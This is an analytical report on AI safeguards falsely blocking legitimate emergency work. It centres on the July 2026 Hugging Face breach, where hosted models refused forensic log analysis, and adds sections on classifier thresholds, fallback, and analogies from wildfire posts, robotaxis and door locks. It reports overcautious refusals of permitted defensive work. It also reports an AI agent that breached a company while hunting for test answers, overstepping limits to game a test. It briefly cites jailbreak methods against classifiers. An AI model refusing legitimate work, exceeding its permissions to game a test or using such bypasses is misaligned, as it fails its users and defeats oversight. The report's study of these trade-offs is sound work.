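# Testing whether AI safeguards block legitimate users in an emergency

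## What it means for a safeguard to block a legitimate user

In July 2026 the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the logs of a break-in. The models' guardrails blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team finished the analysis with a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

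A safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system will do for a user. AI companies build safeguards to stop misuse, and mostly test whether they do. A false block is the opposite failure, in which a safeguard refuses, diverts or degrades a request from a legitimate user, meaning a person or organisation with the authority and a lawful purpose for the task. Safeguards rely mostly on text, which can't always show whether a user has that authority and purpose. A log of attack commands, for example, is the same whoever pastes it in. Even a safeguard that interpreted text perfectly would therefore produce some false blocks.

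The technical literature calls a false block a "false positive", but companies sometimes use the term more narrowly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts a case as a false positive only when a filter fires on content outside the scope the company set for it. Professional virology is within that scope, so a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher's question has worked as designed under Anthropic's definition, even though a legitimate user gets no answer. A company's false-positive rate can therefore be much lower than the rate that specialists in a restricted field would report.

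### The layers of safeguards

Providers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company launched in June 2026: training the model to decline dangerous requests, automated filters that act during a conversation, and later analysis of misuse patterns.

Trained refusal is built into the model itself. Developers train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model learns to refuse more than they intended. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a training request for help with a fake testimonial video. The request also contains innocent phrases such as "create a video", which the model comes to associate with refusing as well. To test this, the researchers removed the harmful intent from training requests and gave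 the harmless remainder to a Llama 3 model. The model declined under 4% of these before refusal training and 71% afterwards, even though harmless examples had carried most of the weight in training. The figure fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to resemble the originals less. The study used small models and a simple training recipe, so the percentages won't carry over to commercial systems, though the mechanism plausibly does.

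A trained refusal looks like ordinary prose to the user. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama model's reply to someone who wanted a website about freedom of speech: "I cannot create a website that features debatable content."

A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can stop them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's earlier design, which had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question across pieces of computer code, or by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The replacement reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Running a careful classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing, so a lighter one screens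 everything and passes on only what it flags as suspicious (about a tenth, in one version) to the careful one, which makes the decision.

What the user sees at this layer varies by provider. Google's developer interface returns an error with a code for the reason, according to its *Safety settings*. Anthropic's reports the call as successful but returns either nothing or an answer that breaks off partway, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial answer. A script that checks only whether the call succeeded could mistake an empty response for an answer, and an automated log search may well treat it as "nothing found". The cause can also be hard to trace. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that the classifiers read everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content the user never typed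 can set them off.

Some systems hand a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. Fable 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. In Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice, the answer is labeled with the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal unless they set up fallback themselves. At launch, Anthropic called fallback a far better experience than a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a reporter triggered a switch that week by asking "What is protein?" Fallback is surely better than a refusal for a question that basic, but its advantage is less obvious for someone who chose the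 stronger model because the weaker one could not do the job.

A safeguard can also degrade an answer without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with a restriction that silently worsened its replies to requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry complaints, it made the restriction visible and apologised. Silent blocks are the hardest kind to measure, because people who don't know that a safeguard has stopped them don't complain, retry or go elsewhere.

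Account flags are based on a longer history of requests than the other layers. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that if its systems rate many of an account's recent requests as risky, it may run extra checks on every request from that account, whatever the topic. The user sees a message about additional safety checks, waits, and then gets either the answer or the words "This content can't be shown". Marking the block as a mistake does not lift the checks immediately. The consequences can be more serious for developers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily revoke access for one end user, or for a whole organisation if it has not given its users separate identifiers. Anyone who needs access back before the seven-day revocation ends must contact support.

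### Two errors and one threshold

A classifier typically scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the company picks. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that score above the threshold. A harmful request that scores below it is missed misuse, or a "false negative" in the technical literature. Lowering the threshold reduces missed misuse but blocks more legitimate work, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores of harmful and legitimate requests don't overlap.

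Google lets developers make part of this choice by setting some filters to block few, some or most doubtful requests. Anthropic makes the choice itself, and openly sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Later in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped their technique in over 99% of cases but, by its own account, flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* suggests that the change affected debugging much more than integration work. On Mercor's software-engineering test, the model's score for integration work fell from 61.33% to 59.33% after the change, while its score for debugging from production-style telemetry,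 which is close to what a team does in an outage, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%.

The trade-off applies to adjusting the threshold of a single classifier, so a system that blocks more than another is not necessarily safer. Across 21 openly available models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, a model called Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and complied with 11.70% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and complied with 0.16%. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation, and also held up better against attackers. The trade-off can therefore justify accepting more false blocks when setting a threshold on a given day, but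 it is a weak reason to leave the classifier as it is.

When misuse is rare, even a good classifier blocks mostly legitimate requests. A hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, it blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

| Invented example | Blocked | Let through | Total |
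|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

About 5,000 of the 5,095 blocks, or 98%, affect legitimate requests, but that alone doesn't show that the classifier is badly set. Suppose the company lowers the threshold until it catches 99 harmful requests, and the false-block rate rises to 2%. The classifier then catches four more harmful requests but blocks about 15,000 more legitimate ones, roughly 3,750 for each extra catch. Many people would accept that if the four requests were for nerve agent recipes, but hardly anyone would if they were for spam. Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on what the 15,000 legitimate requests were for. Averages can mislead here because they count a student who rewords a question the same as a hospital that can't read its own server logs.

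### From requests to tasks

A false-block rate means little without its unit. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1% of legitimate requests, and a task takes 40 requests, as work by an AI agent easily can. If blocks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one block in the task is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

where p is the rate per request and n the number of requests. A rate that sounds negligible per request interrupts a third of the tasks. With 400 requests the figure is 98%.

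A user who is blocked once is usually more likely to be blocked again. Anthropic notes that a user who switches back to the stronger model may be moved back to the weaker one, because the material that set off the classifier is still in the conversation. Anthropic also says that with server-side fallback on, later turns of the same conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. A flag on an account can affect otherwise unrelated requests from that account. If a model's training leads it to refuse because of a phrase in one malware sample, it will tend to refuse the next sample as well.

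How many tasks a safeguard disrupts, and how badly, depends on how its blocks are clustered. Suppose a test has 100 tasks of 40 requests each, and the safeguard blocks 40 of the 4,000 requests, or 1%. If all 40 blocks fall in one task, the safeguard disrupts 1% of tasks and makes that one impossible. If they fall in 40 different tasks, it disrupts 40% of tasks, perhaps mildly.

Published fallback rates for Fable 5 vary with the unit of measurement and the kind of work. At launch, Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, recorded it in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, most of them science questions, and in 2% of tasks on a test of office-type work. For the successor, Fable 5.1, the firm reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text). DeepLearning.AI's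 *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) cites higher rates, including about 35% of tasks on a test of long agent work and nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions at one evaluator. These figures don't contradict each other, but a breach investigator would want the one for biology and cybersecurity questions and would learn almost nothing from Anthropic's figure for all sessions.

### Crisis conditions

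In the rest of this report, "crisis conditions" means the problems that occur together in an emergency: a deadline with harm growing by the minute, unusual material, a surge of requests, and approvers who are hard to reach.

The deadline in an emergency affects how much harm a false block does more than how likely one is. That harm is roughly the length of the delay multiplied by the harm per minute, so spending ten minutes rewording a request is a nuisance for someone writing a tutorial but may be a disaster for someone watching an intruder copy credentials.

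Safeguards block legitimate users more often when the material is unusual. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of everyday chatbot conversations. That rate is a poor guide to how often the classifiers would refuse someone who spends a night working on exploit code. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* tells users that they "should expect high fallback rates" even on routine cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI advises people whose requests its systems have stopped to leave out exploit details they don't need. This is sensible advice for most defensive work, but it is not much use to an investigator trying to find out what the exploit did.

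A surge in requests can trigger safeguards that normal use doesn't. A high volume of risky-looking requests is one of the things that sets off OpenAI's account-level checks, and a team that keeps rewording and resending a blocked request adds to that volume. Anthropic also counts blocked requests against a customer's usage limits. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its limit, the user gets the original refusal. Engineers would call this behaviour fail-secure, after locks that stay shut when the power fails.

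Most ways to get past a false block require a person's approval or help. A verified-access programme, under which a company gives checked users a model with fewer restrictions, helps those who enrolled beforehand. OpenAI says that approval for its programme is not automatic. Everyone else has to contact a support desk, which may not respond in time. The intruder at Hugging Face, for example, moved through its systems over a weekend, when support staff may be unavailable.

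### Benchmarks and exercises

Researchers can study false blocks with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. Al Hasan and Biswas ran four benchmarks, producing over 7 million prompt-response pairs, and had two other AI models label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Anyone can repeat such a test on new models, and with that many responses, they can detect even small differences in rates. But Al Hasan and Biswas ran the models on their own hardware, so they tested only the models' trained refusals, not a provider's classifiers or account flags.

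In an exercise, a team responds to a staged emergency using the tools it would really have. The organisers record how long the team takes to notice a block, what it tries next, whom it calls, and whether it finishes in time. This measures delay and workarounds, which scores on fixed questions cannot. But exercises are slow and expensive, and they yield few observations. An exercise with twenty teams could show that nobody on the night shift knows how to reach the provider, but it could not distinguish a false-block rate of 0.5% per request from one of 1% unless each team sent a great many requests.

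## Incident reports: a blocked breach investigation, removed wildfire posts and stalled robotaxis

The Hugging Face breach is probably the best-documented case in which AI safeguards blocked emergency work. Nearly everything known about the block comes from Hugging Face's own disclosure on 16 July 2026 and its longer technical timeline on 27 July.

### The breach and the refusals

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the intruder's first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July. The intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off the intruder's access on Monday 13 July.

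The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software to run the intruder's code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then gained deeper access, collected credentials for cloud services and server clusters, and spread into several clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous AI agent was running the whole campaign, issuing thousands of commands from many disposable computing environments.

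Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped it detect the intrusion from a combination of several alerts. The company reported no trouble with safeguards at this stage.

The team ran into trouble when it began analysing the log of the intruder's actions, which held more than 17,000 events. It wanted to reconstruct the timeline, extract traces that would show where else the intruder had been, list the credentials it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. At thirty seconds per event, one person would need about 140 hours to read the log. Much of it was also misleading. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, explains in an article for SANS, a security-training organisation, that the agent had filled the log with its own monologues and scattered test code around the servers. The team couldn't tell that code from real rootkits, programs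 that hide an intruder's presence, and it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

The team first sent the material to frontier models, the most capable available, through AI companies' paid developer interfaces. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, working exploit code, and traces of the channel the intruder used to control its machines. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. The company said that using AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It also noted, as a separate benefit, that the stolen credentials in the log never left its own systems.

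When Hugging Face published this account, it didn't know which model had powered the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. The public models that had declined to help investigate the attack were another company's and had their safeguards in place.

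### What Hugging Face recorded and what others added

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face wrote only that using the hosted models "did not work". It named no provider and gave no count of refusals or measured delay. In its 27 July timeline, it named Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. The later wording is weaker because it implies that the models did some of the work. It also can't be used to calculate a false-block rate, because "a large part" could mean 55% or 95%, and the unit could be requests, log events or hours of analysis.

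The number of providers is uncertain too. The first disclosure refers to "providers" in the plural, but both models named later belong to Anthropic. Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, makes the reasonable guess that the team also tried OpenAI's models.

Hugging Face's word "guardrails" could refer to refusals the models learned in training, to separate classifiers, or to both. The fix depends on which it was, because a company can switch off a classifier for a customer it has checked, but a trained refusal stays in the model whoever is asking. Falling back to another model might not have unblocked the investigation. Anthropic usually sends a flagged cybersecurity request from Fable to an Opus model, and an Opus model was among those that refused.

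Other writers filled some of these gaps, but their accounts disagree on the number of models. Forlini (2026), writing a week before the second report in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, mentions a single unnamed model. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, also describes one model and adds that the switch delayed the response. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, refers to several.

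| Account | Models that refused | What it adds about time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Several, unnamed | AI analysis took hours instead of days |
| Forlini, 20 July | One, unnamed | No delay mentioned |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 28 July | "Leading Western AI models" | No delay mentioned |
| Forlini, 29 July, on the second report | Anthropic's Opus and Fable | No delay mentioned |
| Cisco Talos | One "primary cloud LLM" | The switch "delayed their response" |

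Cisco Talos is very likely right that there was some delay, since it takes time to try a model, read its refusal and set up another. But the delay may have been ten minutes or most of a day. Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days doesn't show which, because the company was comparing AI analysis with work by hand. To find out how long the refusals delayed the analysis, we would have to compare the time it took with the time it would have taken if the hosted models hadn't refused.

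Some retellings also get the timing of the refusals wrong. In its disclosure, Hugging Face credited detection of the breach to its alert-sorting system, whose model it did not name, and mentioned GLM-5.2 only for the forensic work that followed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Forlini's first article both say that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as respond to it. The refusals made the attack harder to understand, but there is no sign that they let it go unnoticed.

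It is less clear whether the intruder was still inside when the models refused. Forlini's second article describes the team trying to "fight the attack" with Anthropic's models, which suggests the intruder was still inside. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said only that the refusals came when it started the log analysis, and gave no date. The log it eventually analysed held more than 17,000 events, and Dubach puts the total for the whole campaign at 17,613 actions. The finished analysis must therefore have covered nearly the whole attack, so the team probably completed it when the attack was over or almost over. But the first attempts with the hosted models could have come earlier.

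The harm from a delay depends heavily on when it happened. At its peak the agent performed more than 300 actions an hour, according to Telkom University, so an hour's delay then could have allowed about 300 more. Most of those would have failed, as most of the agent's actions did. After 13 July the harm would have come from other sources, such as stolen credentials that still worked because nobody had yet listed them for cancellation. That is still an emergency, but a slower one than the phrase "fighting the attack" suggests.

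The most thorough outside account is probably the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). It draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team and on what the two companies had disclosed. Nearly 700 security chiefs attended the alliance's 23 July call about the case. The paper describes a "guardrail asymmetry", in which the safeguards that hinder attackers also stop defenders from investigating an attack in progress. Lee reports that the response team reviewed the paper before publication, and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm because he co-wrote it. The team's review makes the paper a better guide than most press coverage to what the team experienced, but the paper is not independent confirmation, because the account of the refusals still comes from Hugging Face and the security chiefs on the call were not witnesses.

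### Whether other organisations could have switched

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to get around the block. Cisco Talos points out that the company's business is hosting open-weight models, and that most organisations don't have the skills to replace a model in the middle of a crisis. A regional hospital or town council that got the same refusals might have had to read the log by hand, so the case probably understates how much a false block would harm a typical victim.

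Hugging Face's business also gives it an interest in what lesson people draw from the incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a security team in the middle of an attack can't rely on tools that may refuse to look at malicious code or cause the provider to flag the team's account. He added that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue had opposed American restrictions on open models before the breach. These are reasons for some caution about using one bad weekend to argue for open models in general, but not for doubting that the refusals happened, particularly as the company later named the models and Anthropic could check its own records.

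The obvious remedy is to have another model ready. Hugging Face, the Cloud Security Alliance and Lee all recommend choosing and testing an open-weight one before an incident. Cisco Talos compares several ways to do it, and each has a serious drawback:

- An organisation can run a model on its own hardware, which removes the provider's safeguards entirely, but buying the processors can take months and running them takes specialists.
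- It can rent dedicated capacity and put its own choice of model there. Such capacity is often scarce, and falling back on shared machines may bring the provider's filters back.
- It can keep a hosted model for most work and automatically send whatever that model refuses to a smaller model under its own control. The two models may then interpret the same request differently.

Cisco Talos's most speculative idea is for an industry to fund one shared model for its defenders. The industry's members would have to agree on rules for using it, and in an attack on the entire sector they would all need it at the same time.

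All of these remedies let defenders bypass the provider's safeguard without making it more accurate, so an organisation without a second model is as likely to be blocked as before. They also make whoever runs the second model responsible for preventing its misuse, and that organisation may not be good at it.

Safeguards can also block defensive work outside emergencies. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, describes asking two coding agents, running Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the security of the writer's team's own open-source project. Both refused, one by stopping partway and the other by proposing to hand the work to a less capable model. Nobody was attacking the project, and the team had time to switch tools. The comparison suggests that the subject matter was enough to cause the refusals at Hugging Face, and that the emergency mainly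 made their consequences worse. It also weakens the idea that Hugging Face was just unlucky, although the evidence is only two reports, both from people who favour open models.

### The argument over American safeguards

Within days, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead official on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in posts the same weekend he accused the leading closed AI companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He also cited a claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. That claim came from one developer who had used the model, so it is anecdotal,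 like the Hugging Face case.

Hugging Face's account supports the first of these statements, because guardrails did impair defensive work, at least for a time. The second doesn't follow from it, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

OpenAI's disclosure, two days after Sacks's posts, made his position harder to defend. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the researchers had deliberately switched off the intruding models' guardrails. The incident is therefore an example of what a very capable model may do with fewer limits, and the victim was the same company whose defenders the guardrails had hindered. This doesn't prove that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but anyone who cites the blocked investigation as a harm caused by safeguards should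 also count the break-in as a possible harm of removing them.

Cisco Talos makes a better argument for Sacks's position than he did. It says attackers don't need to defeat the safeguards on American models, because they can choose an open model with far fewer restrictions or remove the safety training from one. If so, the safeguards slow down defenders, who mostly follow the rules, and barely affect attackers.

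This argument is weaker the further open models lag behind closed ones at attacking computer systems. In late July, experts cited by Axios expected that within months, easily altered open models would match what OpenAI's models had done. By that estimate, safeguards on the strongest closed models were still keeping some capabilities from attackers, but only for a limited time with each generation. Cisco Talos thinks that open models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning. As the gap narrows, blocking a given task on a hosted model prevents less misuse, while a defender who depends on that model loses as much as before. This is a good argument for reconsidering particular restrictions as open models catch up, but not a good one for removing the limits on a new model that can do what no open model yet can.

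Christopher Covino, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes a position between the two in the article that Telkom University reposted. He accepts that stronger safeguards reduce risk, but says they also limit legitimate defence and that determined attackers will find ways around them. He would give vetted defenders models with fewer restrictions and trace what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic already limit access to their most capable cybersecurity models through such programmes, SC Media reports. Vetting lets the provider know who is asking, which it can't learn from the text of a request, but only for defenders who enrolled in advance.

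The government had pushed for tighter safeguards. In June the Trump administration used export controls to stop the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way around Fable's cybersecurity guardrails. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its guardrails. Anthropic regained some access after negotiations that included stricter safeguards. A company in that position has a strong reason to risk blocking legitimate users rather than miss misuse, because officials have shown that they will punish missed misuse and no one has punished false blocks. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. Such a ban could have removed the model Hugging Face turned to after other models' safeguards blocked its investigation, without changing those safeguards.

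### Wildfire posts that a filter took for spam

Older automated controls have also failed in emergencies, and two cases show ways of failing that apply to AI safeguards too. In the first, Facebook's automated moderation system removed dozens of posts with emergency information during California's 2024 wildfire season, including live updates on evacuations and the movement of fires, according to the AI Incident Database's *Emergency responders*. The system marked posts from official sources as spam, including those from the state fire agency Cal Fire and the US Forest Service. The removals continued after users complained, and Facebook acknowledged the problem only after journalists asked about it.

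Posts made in an emergency can look like abuse. Spam filters commonly flag many similar messages sent in a short time, often with links to the same pages. People warning their neighbours about a fire also post the same link repeatedly, and they post faster as the danger increases. If this pattern set off Facebook's filter, an evaluation on ordinary posts would not have revealed the problem, because people seldom post that way on a normal day.

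At Hugging Face, the content of the requests looked suspicious because the evidence the team had to submit consisted of attack commands. In both cases, the feature that made the activity suspicious was also part of what made it useful, so the legitimate users couldn't avoid the filter by behaving more normally. For example, evacuation notices are less useful if a volunteer waits an hour between them.

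The two filters had different information available about the source. A model that receives a log through a developer interface may have little evidence of the sender's identity beyond an account name, whereas a social network can recognise a state fire agency's account and detect links to the agency's website. That information might have been enough to prevent many of the wildfire post removals, even if the filter had been no better at interpreting text.

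### Robotaxis that all asked for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly one-third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's driverless cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what the cars should do, according to the AI Incident Database. There were so many requests at once that the checks caused delays, which reportedly added to the gridlock. City officials ordered the fleet off the road, and Waymo paused its service. The company later announced changes to its software and emergency response.

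The control here was a request for human confirmation, not a refusal. It held up passengers and other drivers, and an unnecessary wait at a junction corresponds to the false block. Each request was arguably sensible on its own, since a dark traffic signal is unusual and a second opinion takes little time when someone is free to give it. The trouble arose because many cars met dark signals at the same time.

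An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a queue can build. Suppose that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and that 5 a minute arrive on a normal day. Most cars then get an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute and holds 600 requests after twenty minutes. A car that joins it then waits half an hour. With 50% more staff, the wait after the same twenty minutes would be about 13 minutes. If the cars could instead handle half of the junctions on their own, it would be 5 minutes with no extra staff.

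Approval steps in AI systems can fail in the same way, when too many requests reach the same staff at once. Many AI agents ask a person before doing something risky, and a customer who is wrongly blocked often has to ask the provider for help. On most days these requests are more or less independent. But when attackers start exploiting a flaw in widely used software, thousands of organisations may begin analysing the same attack within hours, trigger the same classifiers and write to the same support desk. A provider would learn little about how long those customers would wait from its average response time in an ordinary month. Testing a single car or user would not reveal the problem either.

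### From incidents to rates

The Hugging Face case is a single well-supported report, but that is enough to refute the claim that safeguards on hosted models never obstruct emergency response. It also gives test designers realistic details to start from, namely the kind of material that set off the safeguards, the stage of the investigation at which it mattered, and what the team did next. Someone writing test questions without such a report might not think to include a log full of an AI agent's monologues and harmless code that looks like a rootkit.

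Incident reports can't establish the rate at which safeguards block legitimate requests, because calculating it requires total counts of both legitimate requests and blocks, and the reports provide neither. The public would see one report if safeguards obstructed 10 emergency investigations in a year and one in ten victims said so publicly, but also if safeguards obstructed 1,000 and one in a thousand victims did.

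Some kinds of cases are also more likely to become public than others. Hugging Face chose to publish, and the story suited its business. Facebook admitted a problem with the wildfire posts only after journalists asked about them. Waymo's cars stopped in the street, where everyone could see them. A hospital technician who gets a refusal and finishes the job by hand may never mention it to anyone outside the hospital. Incident reports therefore probably over-represent dramatic failures at organisations used to publicity, and miss many small ones.

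Incident reports also don't show how often looser safeguards would have helped attackers. The safeguards that blocked Hugging Face may have stopped real attackers that same weekend, but a thwarted attacker doesn't publish a disclosure. Without an estimate of how many were stopped, we can conclude from this case that the safeguards hindered one legitimate user, but not whether Anthropic had set them too strictly.

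Early incident reports can also change. Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. According to Dubach, the recovered campaign ran for about four and a half days, and the intruder spent about two and a half of them inside the company's systems. Hugging Face also clarified that Modal Labs, a computing company whose platform the intruder had used as a base, had not itself been breached, and that the intruder had got in through an unsecured service belonging to one of Modal's customers. On 20 July Delangue said he believed his team had caught the attack before the people behind it became involved. A day later it emerged that the attack had begun as an OpenAI test. The team's statement that the hosted models refused has held up better than these, probably because the team saw the refusals directly and had to infer much of the rest.

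The Hugging Face account would have been a measurement of one case rather than an anecdote if it had reported how many requests the team sent to each model, how many the safeguards blocked, when the first block came, and when the replacement model began producing useful results. The provider's logs would normally contain the first two figures and the response team's records the last two, so the provider and the blocked customer would have to compile such an account together.

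## Engineering: which way a control should fail, and how false shutdowns are calculated

Designers of door locks and industrial shutdown systems have long planned for two kinds of failure. A control can let danger through, or it can stop people or machinery for no good reason. Lock designers choose what a lock does when its power fails. Process engineers also calculate how often to expect each kind of failure. We can't learn these rates for AI safeguards from incident reports.

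### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

When the power or controller fails, a fail-safe electric lock opens so that people can get out, while a fail-secure lock stays shut to protect what it guards. According to *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin from NIH, the US government's medical research agency, both terms describe the outside of the door, where people need a key or a card. NIH prefers fail-secure locks for most doors because an intruder could get past a fail-safe lock by cutting the power. Firefighters can still enter fail-secure doors with a key or their tools.

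A fail-secure lock doesn't usually trap anyone, because the inside handle keeps working. *QQ fail secure electrified hardware* (2023), from the door hardware and building code website iDigHardware, explains that with ordinary access-control locks, the choice between fail-safe and fail-secure affects only people coming in. A separate, much stricter rule covers people going out. Under OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, part of the American workplace rules, employees must be able to open an exit door from the inside at all times without keys, tools or special knowledge. Employers may not fit any device that could obstruct the exit if it broke. Even the fail-secure doors of NIH's biocontainment laboratories have to meet exit rules.

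A door can therefore block intruders while letting occupants out. It doesn't need to identify anyone, because a person pushing from the inside is nearly always leaving. AI safeguards have no equivalent signal, because a log of attack commands looks the same whoever sends it.

Some buildings have reasons to delay people from leaving. Shops want to stop thieves from using the fire exit, and some hospitals want a warning when a patient wanders off. The usual compromise is a delayed-egress lock. Under the American model codes, according to iDigHardware's *Decoded delayed egress locks* (2026), pushing on the door for up to three seconds sounds an alarm and starts a timer. The door opens after 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority agrees. Staff then have to re-arm the lock by hand, which gives them a reason to find out what happened. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Section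 1010 Doors, Gates and Turnstiles (Fire Code)* makes the countdown irreversible, so a guard can't cancel it.

The lock releases immediately if the power fails or if sprinklers or fire detectors go off. A manual fire alarm doesn't have to release it because, as a reader of the iDigHardware article points out, a shoplifter could then get out by pulling the alarm. iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) describes a similar exception for locked lift lobbies, whose doors must open on a fire alarm unless it came from a manual alarm box. Telling an AI model that there is an emergency is like pulling a manual alarm, because the claim may well be true but an attacker can type the same words.

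Unlocking doors in an emergency also creates a security risk. The 2024 model codes require stairway doors to unlock from the stair side on a fire alarm, so that people can leave a smoky stairwell, although the latch must still hold the door closed. In a comment on the same iDigHardware article, the designer of an office building with several tenants objected that this would give people access to other companies' floors, and the site's author confirmed that it would. The codes accept some risk of theft to prevent deaths, which seems clearly right for a stairwell but less clearly right for a laboratory that stores a deadly virus.

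### The opposite meaning in computer security

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults" for shared computers, meaning that a system should deny access unless a rule grants it. A locksmith would call this fail-secure, so a security engineer and a building manager could both ask for a "fail-safe" design and want opposite things.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an error in a rule that grants permission usually makes the system refuse someone it should admit, and that person complains. An error in a list of forbidden actions makes the system admit someone it should refuse, and perhaps nobody notices. This is a good argument for file permissions in an office, but it depends on the refused person noticing the error and on someone correcting it in time. The person may not notice if a script treats an empty answer as "nothing found",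 and the correction may come too late if the support desk is closed for the weekend.

General-purpose AI models mostly don't follow the 1975 advice. They allow by default, answering anything that their safeguards don't flag as dangerous. There is probably no alternative, since no company could list every acceptable question in advance. A verified-access programme is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, because the extra abilities stay locked until the company grants them.

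Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of their principles, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's alarmed emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The example fits both meanings of the term only because the people the door must block and the people it must let through are on opposite sides of it.

### The cockpit door

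The danger can be on either side of a cockpit door. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced doors to keep attackers out. The official report on the 2015 Germanwings crash, by the French air-accident investigation bureau (BEA, 2016), describes the lock on the Airbus A320 involved.

Someone in the cabin asks for entry by typing a code on a keypad, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can check a camera picture and hold a switch to unlock the door. If they do nothing, the door stays locked.

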